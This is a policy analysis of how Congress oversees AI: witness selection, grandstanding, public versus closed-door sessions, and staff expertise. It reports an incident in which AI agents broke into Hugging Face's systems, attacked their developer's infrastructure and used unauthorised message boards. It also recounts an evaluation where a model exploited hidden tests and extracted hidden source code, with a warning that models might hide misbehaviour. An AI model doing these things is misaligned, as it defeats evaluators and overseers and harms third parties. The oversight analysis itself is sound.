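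To compare what these groups contribute, they calculated the share of words associated with analysis in each witness's testimony, using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and researchers had the highest shares, while private citizens and representatives of religious groups had the lowest. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more of these words than private citizens did. The difference is small and the measure is crude, because the share of analytical words doesn't show whether an executive has disclosed anything or a parent has described a harm that no company has reported.

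The mix of witnesses also depends on why the chair is holding the hearing. Committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and companies when they had no bill to consider, and relatively more labour unions, trade associations and membership groups when they were considering a particular bill. These groups could tell legislators who would support or oppose it. The "Rogue AI" hearing of September 2026 looks more like the first kind, with three AI safety researchers and a law professor among its five witnesses, although Hawley had announced a bill the day before.

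Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's opponents held the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies was 2.6 percentage points lower. The share from think tanks and universities was two points higher, a large change relative to its average of 9.3 per cent. The drop in officials was concentrated in hearings on the president's priorities. Democrats take over the House in January 2027 with Trump still president, so its AI hearings will probably include somewhat fewer officials and more academics. But a difference of two or three witnesses in every hundred is little help in predicting the makeup of any one panel.

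The same study includes a test of what happens when Congress loses in-house expertise. After the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, the share of researchers among the witnesses fell by at least 24 per cent in the two House committees that had relied on the office most, compared with other committees. The fall is surprising, since these committees might have invited more outside experts to make up for the loss. But Congress cut committee staff at the same time, and the affected group has only two committees, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the closure caused.

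These findings do not show what members learned. The data end in 2018, before most of the hearings on frontier AI, and a witness's employer is a rough guide to what the witness knows. For example, an engineer from a frontier developer would count as a corporate witness, and a think-tank lawyer with no technical training as a researcher.

### Grandstanding and its rewards

Grandstanding means using hearing time to make political statements rather than to obtain information. Park, in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, measured it in 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. She showed online workers pairs of paragraphs from members' statements and asked which was closer to grandstanding. Her definition covered praising or denouncing a person or institution, taking a position on a policy, and asking questions meant to embarrass a witness. Park then trained computer models on the workers'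 30,000 comparisons and used them to score more than a million statements from 0 to 100. The models' scores correlated at 0.70 with the workers' on 300 paragraphs kept out of the training, which is good but leaves plenty of room for error in individual statements.

Park compared each member with the same person in other Congresses, which removes the influence of stable traits such as personality. Members' grandstanding scores were higher when they were in the minority than when they were in the majority, by 0.6 points under divided government and 1.3 points under unified government. These effects are fairly modest, since a member's score normally varied from one Congress to another with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Chairs grandstanded less than other members. Park's explanation is that members with little power over legislation make speeches instead.

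In *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) found more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how to carry them out. If that pattern holds, a hearing on an AI break-in would attract more grandstanding than one on how the government should test models.

These speeches may win members some votes. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, linked her grandstanding scores to election results and found that a one-point rise in a member's score was associated with a gain of 0.07 percentage points in vote share at the next election. A fairly typical rise of 4.3 points would therefore go with a gain of 0.3 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close race. Members who were more effective at passing bills did not gain votes for it, but they did receive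 more money from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign donations. Those committees did not respond to grandstanding.

Park calls these findings correlational. A member might make more speeches in a period when something else is also making them popular, and the results were mixed when she allowed for a separate trend in each member's vote. The benefit also seemed to depend on public interest, which she judged by how many members spoke at a hearing. It appeared in hearings where many spoke and turned negative in obscure ones.

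The scores are also relative, so they can't show what share of the time in AI hearings is wasted. And grandstanding isn't always a waste. When Hawley said "if you break it, you pay for it", he was taking a position on a policy, which would fit Park's definition of grandstanding, but he was also telling AI companies and other senators what kind of law he wanted.

### Pressure on presidents, agencies and companies

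Hearings can also damage the people or institutions they investigate. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) identified 3,507 hearings between 1953 and 2006 that investigated alleged misconduct in the executive branch. The more days of these hearings there were in a month, the lower the president's approval rating tended to be, after allowing for the economy, wars and other major events. In a separate summary of the research, Kriner and Schickler (2014) compared the damage from a sustained investigation to that from a fall in consumer confidence.

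One objection is that unpopular presidents attract investigations. To address this, Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress was in session each month. Congress holds more investigative hearings when it is in session, and they saw no other way the calendar should affect a president's popularity. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, because members in session also attack the president in floor debates and block his bills.

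They also ran a survey experiment, which avoids that problem. People who read about charges of misconduct from a congressional committee reacted more strongly than people who read the same charges from another source, so a formal investigation seems to add credibility to an accusation. Routine oversight had no measurable effect on approval across another 9,761 hearings that contained no specific allegation of misconduct.

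These results are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because a company does not depend on public approval in the way a president does. Companies have to consider customers, investors, recruits and lawsuits, none of which the study measured. Hearings may even help an executive who comes across well. Altman's first appearance in 2023 went smoothly enough for a senator to ask whether he would be qualified to run the proposed regulator.

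The case for hearings is stronger when they question federal agencies, which depend on Congress for their money and legal powers. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed for it. If that holds for AI, members might achieve more by questioning the officials who test models than the companies, because Congress can cut or increase an agency's budget.

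A Brookings paper (2016) examined the 100 most significant investigations of breakdowns in the executive branch between 1945 and 2012. It concluded that divided government was not the main cause of bad investigations and did not prevent investigations from having a lasting effect. Other factors better predicted how investigators did their work and whether it had an impact. This suggests that Democrats' investigations of a Republican administration in 2027 won't necessarily be partisan or achieve little.

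### Fire alarms and unreported AI incidents

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress oversees agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress routinely examines agencies' work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on citizens, companies and interest groups to complain, and investigates when they do. They argued that fire alarm oversight is usually more efficient, because the people affected do most of the monitoring. A Congress that rarely inspects agencies may therefore have more control over them than it appears to.

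The theory concerns government agencies, which often have to publish proposed rules, accept comments and explain their decisions. These procedures let outsiders object before much harm occurs. AI companies have no comparable duty to announce what they are training or testing. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, noted that some scholars equated delegation with giving up control, because officials know more than legislators and can mislead them. This concern applies more strongly to a frontier AI company, which knows far more about its unreleased models than anyone in Congress.

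Fire-alarm oversight works only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to its source and is willing to complain. The Hugging Face incident met these conditions fairly well because the agents broke into another company's systems. Other events that summer, such as the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, had no outside victim. An agent that deceives its testers may not harm anybody outside the lab, although its behaviour could be an important warning.

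When an incident stays inside a company, only employees or evaluators the company has let in can raise the alarm, and they risk losing their jobs or their access if they do. California has required large developers to report some critical safety incidents to a state agency since January 2026, but there is no equivalent federal law. Kim pointed to this gap at the "Rogue AI" hearing, complaining that nobody knew how many incidents remained undisclosed. A committee that hears of no incidents cannot tell whether any have happened.

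Hall and Miler (2008) point out that when oversight relies on outsiders to raise the alarm, individual legislators sometimes have to intervene before it can work. Hawley did so in September 2026 with his letter to Altman and the hearing that followed. But members tend to respond to the loudest alarm. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology investigations that lawmakers say they plan to pursue. Most of its entries from 23 November to 1 December concern Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the company's chips reaching China. The Huang affair may well deserve the attention, but it competes with loss of control for the same committees' time.

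Police patrols for AI would mean regular testing or inspection, whether or not anybody had complained. Examples include Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal for Energy Department testing and Hobbhahn's proposal to embed independent researchers in AI companies. Patrols are expensive, need technically skilled staff, and will often find nothing. They make most sense for irreversible harms, because a complaint to Congress comes too late if the first visible sign of a dangerous model is a catastrophe. For harms that are limited and easy to see, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, complaints and lawsuits may be enough.

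### Altman's licensing proposal

The three cases below are more direct evidence on AI, though none shows what would have happened without a hearing. In the first, Altman proposed licensing at a hearing held by Blumenthal and Hawley, who included it in their joint framework four months later. No federal licensing law followed, and in September 2026 there were still no federal laws governing AI systems or the companies that develop them, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

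The most plausible causal link is between the testimony and the framework, because the same two senators were involved in both. But Marcus and Russell had also asked for an agency, so Altman was only one possible influence. His contribution was probably more political than informative, because a request for licensing sounds more reasonable when it comes from a company that would have to apply for the licence.

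The closest thing to an official result was an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This was much weaker than a licensing requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The administration had been negotiating safety commitments with AI companies for months, so the order's date alone is poor evidence that the Senate hearing caused it.

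The hearing left a record that anyone could compare with Altman's opposition to pre-release approval in 2025. But testimony does not bind a witness to a position, and the proposal lost its most prominent industry supporter without Congress voting on it.

### The insiders and the whistleblower bill

The former employees who testified in September 2024 asked for whistleblower protections. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Its cosponsors came from both parties and included Hawley. The bill would prohibit companies from punishing staff who report AI security weaknesses or dangers to the public, including dangers that arise from legal conduct. Whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

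In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the bill would make fire alarms safer to use. It would depend on an employee noticing a problem and being willing to take a risk, and it would not require companies to report anything. But a warning like Saunders's about OpenAI's access controls might reach an investigator while the company could still fix the weakness.

The bill came eight months after insiders testified, but the campaign began before the hearing. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including Saunders and Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for similar protections. That August, Grassley wrote to OpenAI about employment agreements that might discourage staff from speaking to regulators. The hearing therefore could not have been what first interested him, though it may have helped to recruit cosponsors or given the subject more publicity.

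The bill had not become law by September 2026, if NPR's account of federal law is correct. If it lapses in January 2027, anyone who reintroduces it can still use the insiders' testimony.

### Chatbot harm and the GUARD Act

Testimony led to a bill most quickly when it concerned children. On 16 September 2025, Hawley chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on the harm AI chatbots can do. The witnesses included the father of Adam Raine and the mother of Sewell Setzer, two teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. Six weeks later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages.

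The parents' testimony would probably have scored low on Ban and colleagues' measure of analytical language, but it gave senators specific accounts of what chatbots had told children, and the bill addressed the same kind of harm. The link between testimony and bill looks stronger than in the whistleblower case because Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wrote the bill so soon afterwards. But both families had already sued the companies, and their lawsuits had received wide coverage. Hawley may have held the hearing to build support for a bill he already wanted. If so, the short gap between the hearing and the bill is weak evidence that the testimony changed anyone's mind.

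The companies' behaviour is just as hard to explain. The day after the senators introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI, whose chatbot Setzer had used, announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The timing suggests that Congress had some influence, but the company was also defending lawsuits. In January 2026 it settled several, including one by Setzer's family. NPR has counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms. An investigator would need to see the company's internal discussions to separate the effect of Congress from that of the courts.

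The hearing may also have helped keep the subject on the agenda. In June 2026 John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed federal child-safety rules for chatbot providers (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A month later Kim and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill to require parental safeguards and ban chatbots from romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). More bills suggest more interest, but they can also mean that senators disagree about the remedy or each want credit for their own bill.

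States moved faster, filling what PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes as a gap left by Congress. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot-safety bills by August 2026. Some became law, but NPR found that the technology industry had helped to draft many of the bills, and that some of the new laws exempt most of the popular chatbots. Passing a law therefore doesn't prove that lawmakers acted on what the parents had told them. Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues against the GUARD Act's main tools, which are bans and age verification, and prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards.

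A Senate committee advanced four proposals to protect children online, some of which cover AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed a different package, which several senators called "toothless". As with the whistleblower bill, NPR's account implies that the GUARD Act was not law in September 2026, a year after the parents testified.

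## Should lawmakers hear about AI risk in public or in private?

Altman's licensing proposal is on the public record because he made it at a hearing. Closed-door briefings for lawmakers usually leave no published record. Supporters of these briefings say people speak more frankly in private and some facts are too sensitive for a public hearing.

### The AI Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, announced a series of private meetings on AI to supplement committee hearings. He said that hearings with five-minute rounds of questions were too slow, and that AI would have "evolved into something new" by the time Congress acted, according to MeriTalk's *Senate AI Caucus Co-Chairs Preview Closed-Door AI Forum*. His co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of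 Indiana.

Senators held nine AI Insight Forums with more than 150 experts between 13 September and 6 December 2023. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who attended. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, where the guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as well as union and civil rights leaders. The senators could not ask questions. Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, but they disagreed about how.

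Only two senators besides the hosts attended the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk. Its 17 guests included Bengio, Russell and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Schumer began by giving each guest up to 30 seconds to estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence would end in doom. Russell said later that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Senators would want to know about such a link when judging a witness, but outsiders cannot check Russell's account because the Senate has not published a transcript.

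*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, collects statements from the hosts and guests. His office published similar pages for other forums, and journalists learned more by interviewing participants. But these statements do not show who challenged a claim or how the speaker replied. Prepared statements would not have included the exchange in May 2023 when Marcus pressed Altman about his worst fear.

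The hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Senate roadmap. They asked Congress to raise non-defence spending on AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year. That figure came from an earlier report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, not from the forums.

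The roadmap was much less specific about risk. It encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed industry standards. It asked Senate committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, and to work out when the law should require testing before release. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". Much of the document left the hard questions to the committees, which would have had to hold hearings on them anyway.

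### Did secrecy cost the Senate a law?

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the forums were a consequential mistake. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries' AI policies, and they had already objected to the private format in a June 2023 letter to Schumer. They say the forums gave executives extraordinary access to senators but left the press and the public with little understanding of the proposals or of the need to act. They think this contributed to the failure of bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk AI systems and personal data. They want the next majority leader to hold public hearings early in 2027. Senate Democrats chose Schumer for that job the week Hickok and Rotenberg's article appeared, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*.

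The complaint about access is well founded, at least for the first forum, where about 60 per cent of the guests were public figures from prominent technology companies. The claim that secrecy helped to stop the bills is harder to support, because the Senate also held public hearings on AI that autumn, including three in the week of the first forum. Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, which they developed alongside public hearings, did not become law either.

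Public opinion also complicates the argument. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press. Congress still had not passed a general AI law. People can be concerned about AI without understanding it, and public hearings might have helped them judge particular bills, but a lack of public support doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to passing one. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, though that explanation also serves his own interests.

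The forums may still have slowed the Senate down. The four hosts spent the autumn of 2023 on them and published the roadmap in May 2024, less than eight months before that Congress ended and its unfinished bills lapsed. Faster committee work might have produced a bill in those months, though the bill would have needed 60 votes.

### What lawmakers can do in private

Rounds defended the first forum by saying that executives might be "a little bit more candid" behind closed doors. Members might be too, since they can admit that they don't understand something without giving an opponent a clip to use in a campaign. Senators at the first forum couldn't benefit from this because they had to stay silent. Members also don't always need privacy to make such admissions. Brecheen publicly described himself and many colleagues as non-experts. Still, Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told reporters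 that she had expected the first forum to be "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot. This is only one senator's account, but direct evidence that any session taught a member something is rare.

Protecting classified and commercial information is a stronger reason for privacy. An AI company explaining how its agents escaped might have to describe a weakness it has not yet fixed, and a public answer could help attackers. In a closed session, a committee could examine the details OpenAI redacted from the Hugging Face assessment and decide for itself whether they needed to stay secret.

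Privacy can also help the parties bargain. Binder and Lee (2013), in *Making Deals in Congress*, argue that private negotiation lets legislators explore options and assemble packages before outside groups attack the parts. Suppose a Democrat offers to override some state AI laws in return for mandatory federal testing of frontier models. If only the first half of the offer leaks, the Democrat's allies may block the deal before they learn what they would get in exchange. Binder and Lee accept that secrecy reduces accountability. Their argument is about legislators trading concessions, so it gives little support for letting a chief executive describe a company's safety record in private.

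The best-known evidence that publicity changes what people say comes from the Federal Reserve. Until 1993, most participants in its interest-rate committee meetings did not know that staff kept word-for-word transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts after a five-year delay. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used the transcripts to compare how often members disagreed aloud with the chairman's interest-rate proposals before and after the change. They found that members became less willing to voice dissent once they knew the transcripts would be published.

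A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in economic conditions that gave members less to argue about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, partly addressed this problem by comparing less experienced members with more experienced ones. They reasoned that newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations and so should react more to publicity. They found signs of both conformity and better preparation, and their measure of members' influence suggested that the preparation mattered more.

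Both studies concern a small group of officials who have to reach a joint decision. That is fairly close to senators negotiating the text of a bill, but much less like a hearing, where members rarely try to persuade each other and witnesses have no vote.

### The Sanders briefing and the "Rogue AI" hearing

On 16 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, held a one-hour private briefing on the dangers of AI. His letter inviting senators from both parties mentioned the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the incident. No frontier developer had a speaker, according to The Next Web.

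John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator to attend Sanders's private session, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites NBC News. Several Republicans spoke at the public "Rogue AI" hearing two weeks later. But subcommittee members attend hearings as part of their job, while any senator could ignore an invitation from Sanders, who had proposed a pause in AI development. The difference in attendance is therefore weak evidence of whether Republicans prefer public or private sessions.

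The briefing was private, but its main message still reached the news. Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Tegmark then called in an interview for an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, according to Cirrone's *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (2026). Senators may have asked franker questions in private than they would have on camera, but no published evidence shows whether they did.

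Chris Painter, who testified at the public hearing, and Cotra both had close knowledge of the Hugging Face investigation. A staff member drafting a bill in 2027 can look up exactly what Painter said under oath and which senators questioned him, but would have to rely on notes or attendees' memories for Cotra's briefing. The false-statements law probably does not apply to the briefing, because a single senator arranged it rather than a committee. That matters little when outside researchers are giving their opinions, but it would matter a good deal if an executive were describing their company's conduct.

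Public sessions can be one-sided as well. In April 2026 Sanders held a livestreamed discussion with Tegmark and three other researchers, two of them from China. All four agreed that prominent warnings about human extinction were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), so viewers did not hear from anyone who disagreed.

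### Jensen Huang's private and public testimony

The closest comparison concerns chips reaching China rather than AI safety. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered lawmakers' questions about how the company's chips had got there, first in private and then in public. They also asked about his relationship with a former executive at Megaspeed whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling, denies wrongdoing.

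On 1 December, the Republican chairs and top Democrats of the House Foreign Affairs and China committees interviewed Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang for about 12 hours, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO*. An equal split would have given each of the four lawmakers about three hours, enough for plenty of follow-up questions.

Questioning Huang in private did not guarantee answers. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). That is roughly once every three minutes. The figures come from the committees, whose chairs accused him of "willful blindness". Without a similar count for the public hearing, the figures don't show that he was more evasive in private.

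The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in public for nearly four hours on 3 December. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. In his private House interview he had been less definite, saying that he had "seen reports". One would expect the opposite if privacy made executives more candid.

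The order of the sessions may explain some of the difference. Huang had two days to reconsider his answers, during which Nvidia's general counsel gave the House committees an account that contradicted his, according to lawmakers quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). On the evening of the interview, House members told reporters much of what Huang had said, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Senators therefore knew where to press him, and the private interview may have made the public hearing more effective.

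The House committees published a 253-page transcript on 4 December, three days after the interview. Anyone can now compare Huang's answers in the two sessions, but not the answers guests gave at the Insight Forums. A year earlier, Huang had met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, without the Democrats. The Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that most of the senators who attended declined to discuss the meeting. The House interview was also closed, but it included both parties and left a full record.

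Closed sessions also let whoever runs them choose which lawmakers hear the evidence. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that House Republicans kept the Intelligence Committee out of the December interview. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the committee's top Democrat, said its regular briefings made it especially well placed to ask how the chips had reached China. Members without a seat on the panel can at least watch a public hearing.

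### Combining private and public sessions

For questions about what a company knew and did, committees could copy the House interview, in which both parties question a witness at length and a transcript follows. Staff from both parties could remove classified information and unfixed security weaknesses before publication. The company could request other redactions, but the committee would decide. A fixed deadline for publication would matter because models change quickly. Under the Fed's five-year rule, a transcript of the first Insight Forum would stay private until September 2028.

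A published summary is better suited to an exploratory session, where a full transcript might discourage basic questions. It could list who attended, the main claims and the evidence for them, and where the speakers disagreed. A summary of the eighth forum could have reported the range of probabilities that guests gave, and how many of those who answered zero worked for or invested in AI companies, without saying who gave which answer. The two parties might agree on a bland text by leaving out whatever they disagreed about. Letting each side add its own views, as members already can in committee reports on bills, would reduce that risk.

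When only some of the evidence is sensitive, a committee can hold a public hearing and then continue in a closed session. The intelligence committees often do this for their annual hearings on threats to the United States. At a hearing on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's executives could say in public when staff learned what the agents were doing and how the staff responded, then describe any unfixed weaknesses in private. If an executive refused to answer a public question on security grounds, members could ask it again in the closed session and judge whether the refusal had been justified.

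## How much technical expertise does Congress have?

Long interviews and published transcripts help Congress only if a member or staffer knows what to ask. Much of what AI companies tell lawmakers about their models rests on tests whose results can depend heavily on how the testers score them. A good example is METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in late June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

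### Three results from one test

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this from the model's results on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The length is the time a person would need, so a horizon of 11 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 11 hours, not that it can work alone for 11 hours.

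METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

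| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, and METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. A company could quote the lowest to persuade senators that its model was unremarkable, or the highest to impress investors. An informed staffer who expected a witness to use one of these figures might give the senator the following questions.

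1. How did the testers treat cheating, and what would the figure be under the other rules? A witness who quotes one row of the table would then have to disclose the other two.
2. How wide is the margin of error? The interval around 71 hours runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work, so the 71 tells a senator very little.
3. Which tasks did the testers leave out? Discarding the cheating attempts may sound like a fair compromise, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative.
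4. What did the instructions tell the model? METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so a lower cheating rate might come from new wording rather than a better model.
5. What does a 50 per cent success rate mean for the harm we are worried about? It would be far too low for software that runs a hospital, but it may be plenty for an attacker who can keep trying.
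6. Could the company have stopped the testers from publishing their conclusions? METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

A senator with five minutes might get through three of these. The first is probably the most useful because it is short and hard to evade.

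A careful generalist could write most of the questions from METR's post in an afternoon, and none of them requires somebody who can build an AI model. It would be harder to check METR's broader judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this judgement partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A staffer would need access to those scores and recent experience of evaluating models to say whether METR was right.

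Expertise also helps when the obvious reading of a result is wrong. METR warned that a large drop in cheating by a company's next model, which a senator might welcome, could be a bad sign because the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. That reassurance looks weaker in hindsight, since OpenAI's agents were already using their unauthorised message boards by then.

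### Fewer policy staff in the House

Committee staff are usually the people in Congress who know a subject best. A new Republican majority cut House committee staff by about a third, from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995, according to *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023). The number never recovered, and in 2023 it was 1,170.

The Senate's committees also lost staff in 1995 but later rebuilt. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) lists 1,194 committee staff in 2022, about 10 per cent more than in 1977. Among the committees that have dealt with frontier AI, Judiciary had 136 staff, Homeland Security had 105 and Commerce had 71. These staff cover all of their committees' work, so probably only a few on each committee spend much time on AI. Both reports count names in telephone directories, which may miss some staff and include others who have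 left.

House members' personal offices have stayed at about 15 people each, but more of them now work in the member's district, where they mainly help constituents. The share working in Washington fell from 64 per cent in 1977 to 55 per cent in 2023, according to Petersen. Furnas and LaPira report a steeper fall for Congress in *Congressional Brain Drain*, from more than 70 per cent in the 1970s to 50 per cent. They also surveyed nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019 and found overwork, low pay, high turnover and little policy experience. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show how well staff understand today's models.

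Members have also chosen to spend less of their budgets on policy staff. *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (Crosson, Furnas and colleagues, 2021) classified the jobs of 120,000 House staff using payroll records and staff directories. The median office spent 27.1 per cent of its allowance on staff who worked on legislation in the Congress that began in 1995, and 18.3 per cent in the Congress that began in 2013. When the House cut office budgets after 2010, members reduced spending on these staff rather than on those who dealt with constituents and the press.

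Their explanation is that party leaders now write most major bills, so an ordinary member gains less from employing a policy specialist. Majorities have also become less secure, which makes re-election work more valuable to the whole party. If they are right, larger budgets for members may not buy much expertise, because members could spend the money on communications. Money for committees or a shared office would be harder to divert.

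More recent figures from First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* suggest the problem persists. Legislative staff make up about 21 per cent of the House workforce, and interns and other temporary staff about 19 per cent. These are shares of labour, so they are not comparable with Crosson and colleagues' shares of spending. An intern can summarise METR's post but will probably have left by the time the company testifies.

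Congress's need for policy staff has grown. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended "Chevron deference", under which judges generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress now has more reason to settle technical details itself, such as which models count as frontier AI. At a House hearing on how to respond to the ruling, conservative and liberal experts all recommended more staff, according to Saksa of Roll Call.

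### Pay and turnover

The median House legislative assistant, who typically handles several policy subjects for one member, earned $78,605 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025). The median was $120,715 for legislative directors and $120,873 for professional staff members on committees (all three figures are in 2025 dollars). These salaries are decent for generalists, but AI companies can offer technical people pay and shares that Congress could not match, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Congress therefore competes for them mostly by offering interesting work and a chance to serve the public.

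Congress also struggles to keep its staff. House staff turnover was 55 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2020, according to Hetrick (2023), in *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*. The House responded by raising office budgets by 21 per cent and setting a minimum salary of $45,000. Retention improved by 8 per cent in 2022, but turnover was still the second highest since at least 2001. Other things changed as the pandemic eased, so the pay rise may not explain all of the improvement.

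Nobody seems to publish a count of technically trained staff in member and committee offices. Petersen could not find even an official count of all House staff. The best figures come from the agencies these offices share.

### GAO's technology team

GAO's STAA team had 49 staff in 2019 and 166 at the end of September 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). GAO planned to have 175 a year later if Congress provided the money. The staff hold more than 100 advanced degrees in technical subjects, including 42 doctorates, but in fields as varied as microbiology, nuclear physics and aerospace engineering. The team's Innovation Lab, the part closest to AI, has 15 people, eight of them data scientists. Much of the lab's work is building tools for GAO's own auditors.

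GAO already gives committees the kind of help needed in the METR example. Over two years it helped committee staff prepare for 15 hearings on science and technology, sometimes by drafting questions for witnesses. In July 2024 it commented on a draft AI bill within 24 hours. It also gave more than 67 technical consultations on AI in 2023 and 2024, or about three a month for a legislature of 535 voting members.

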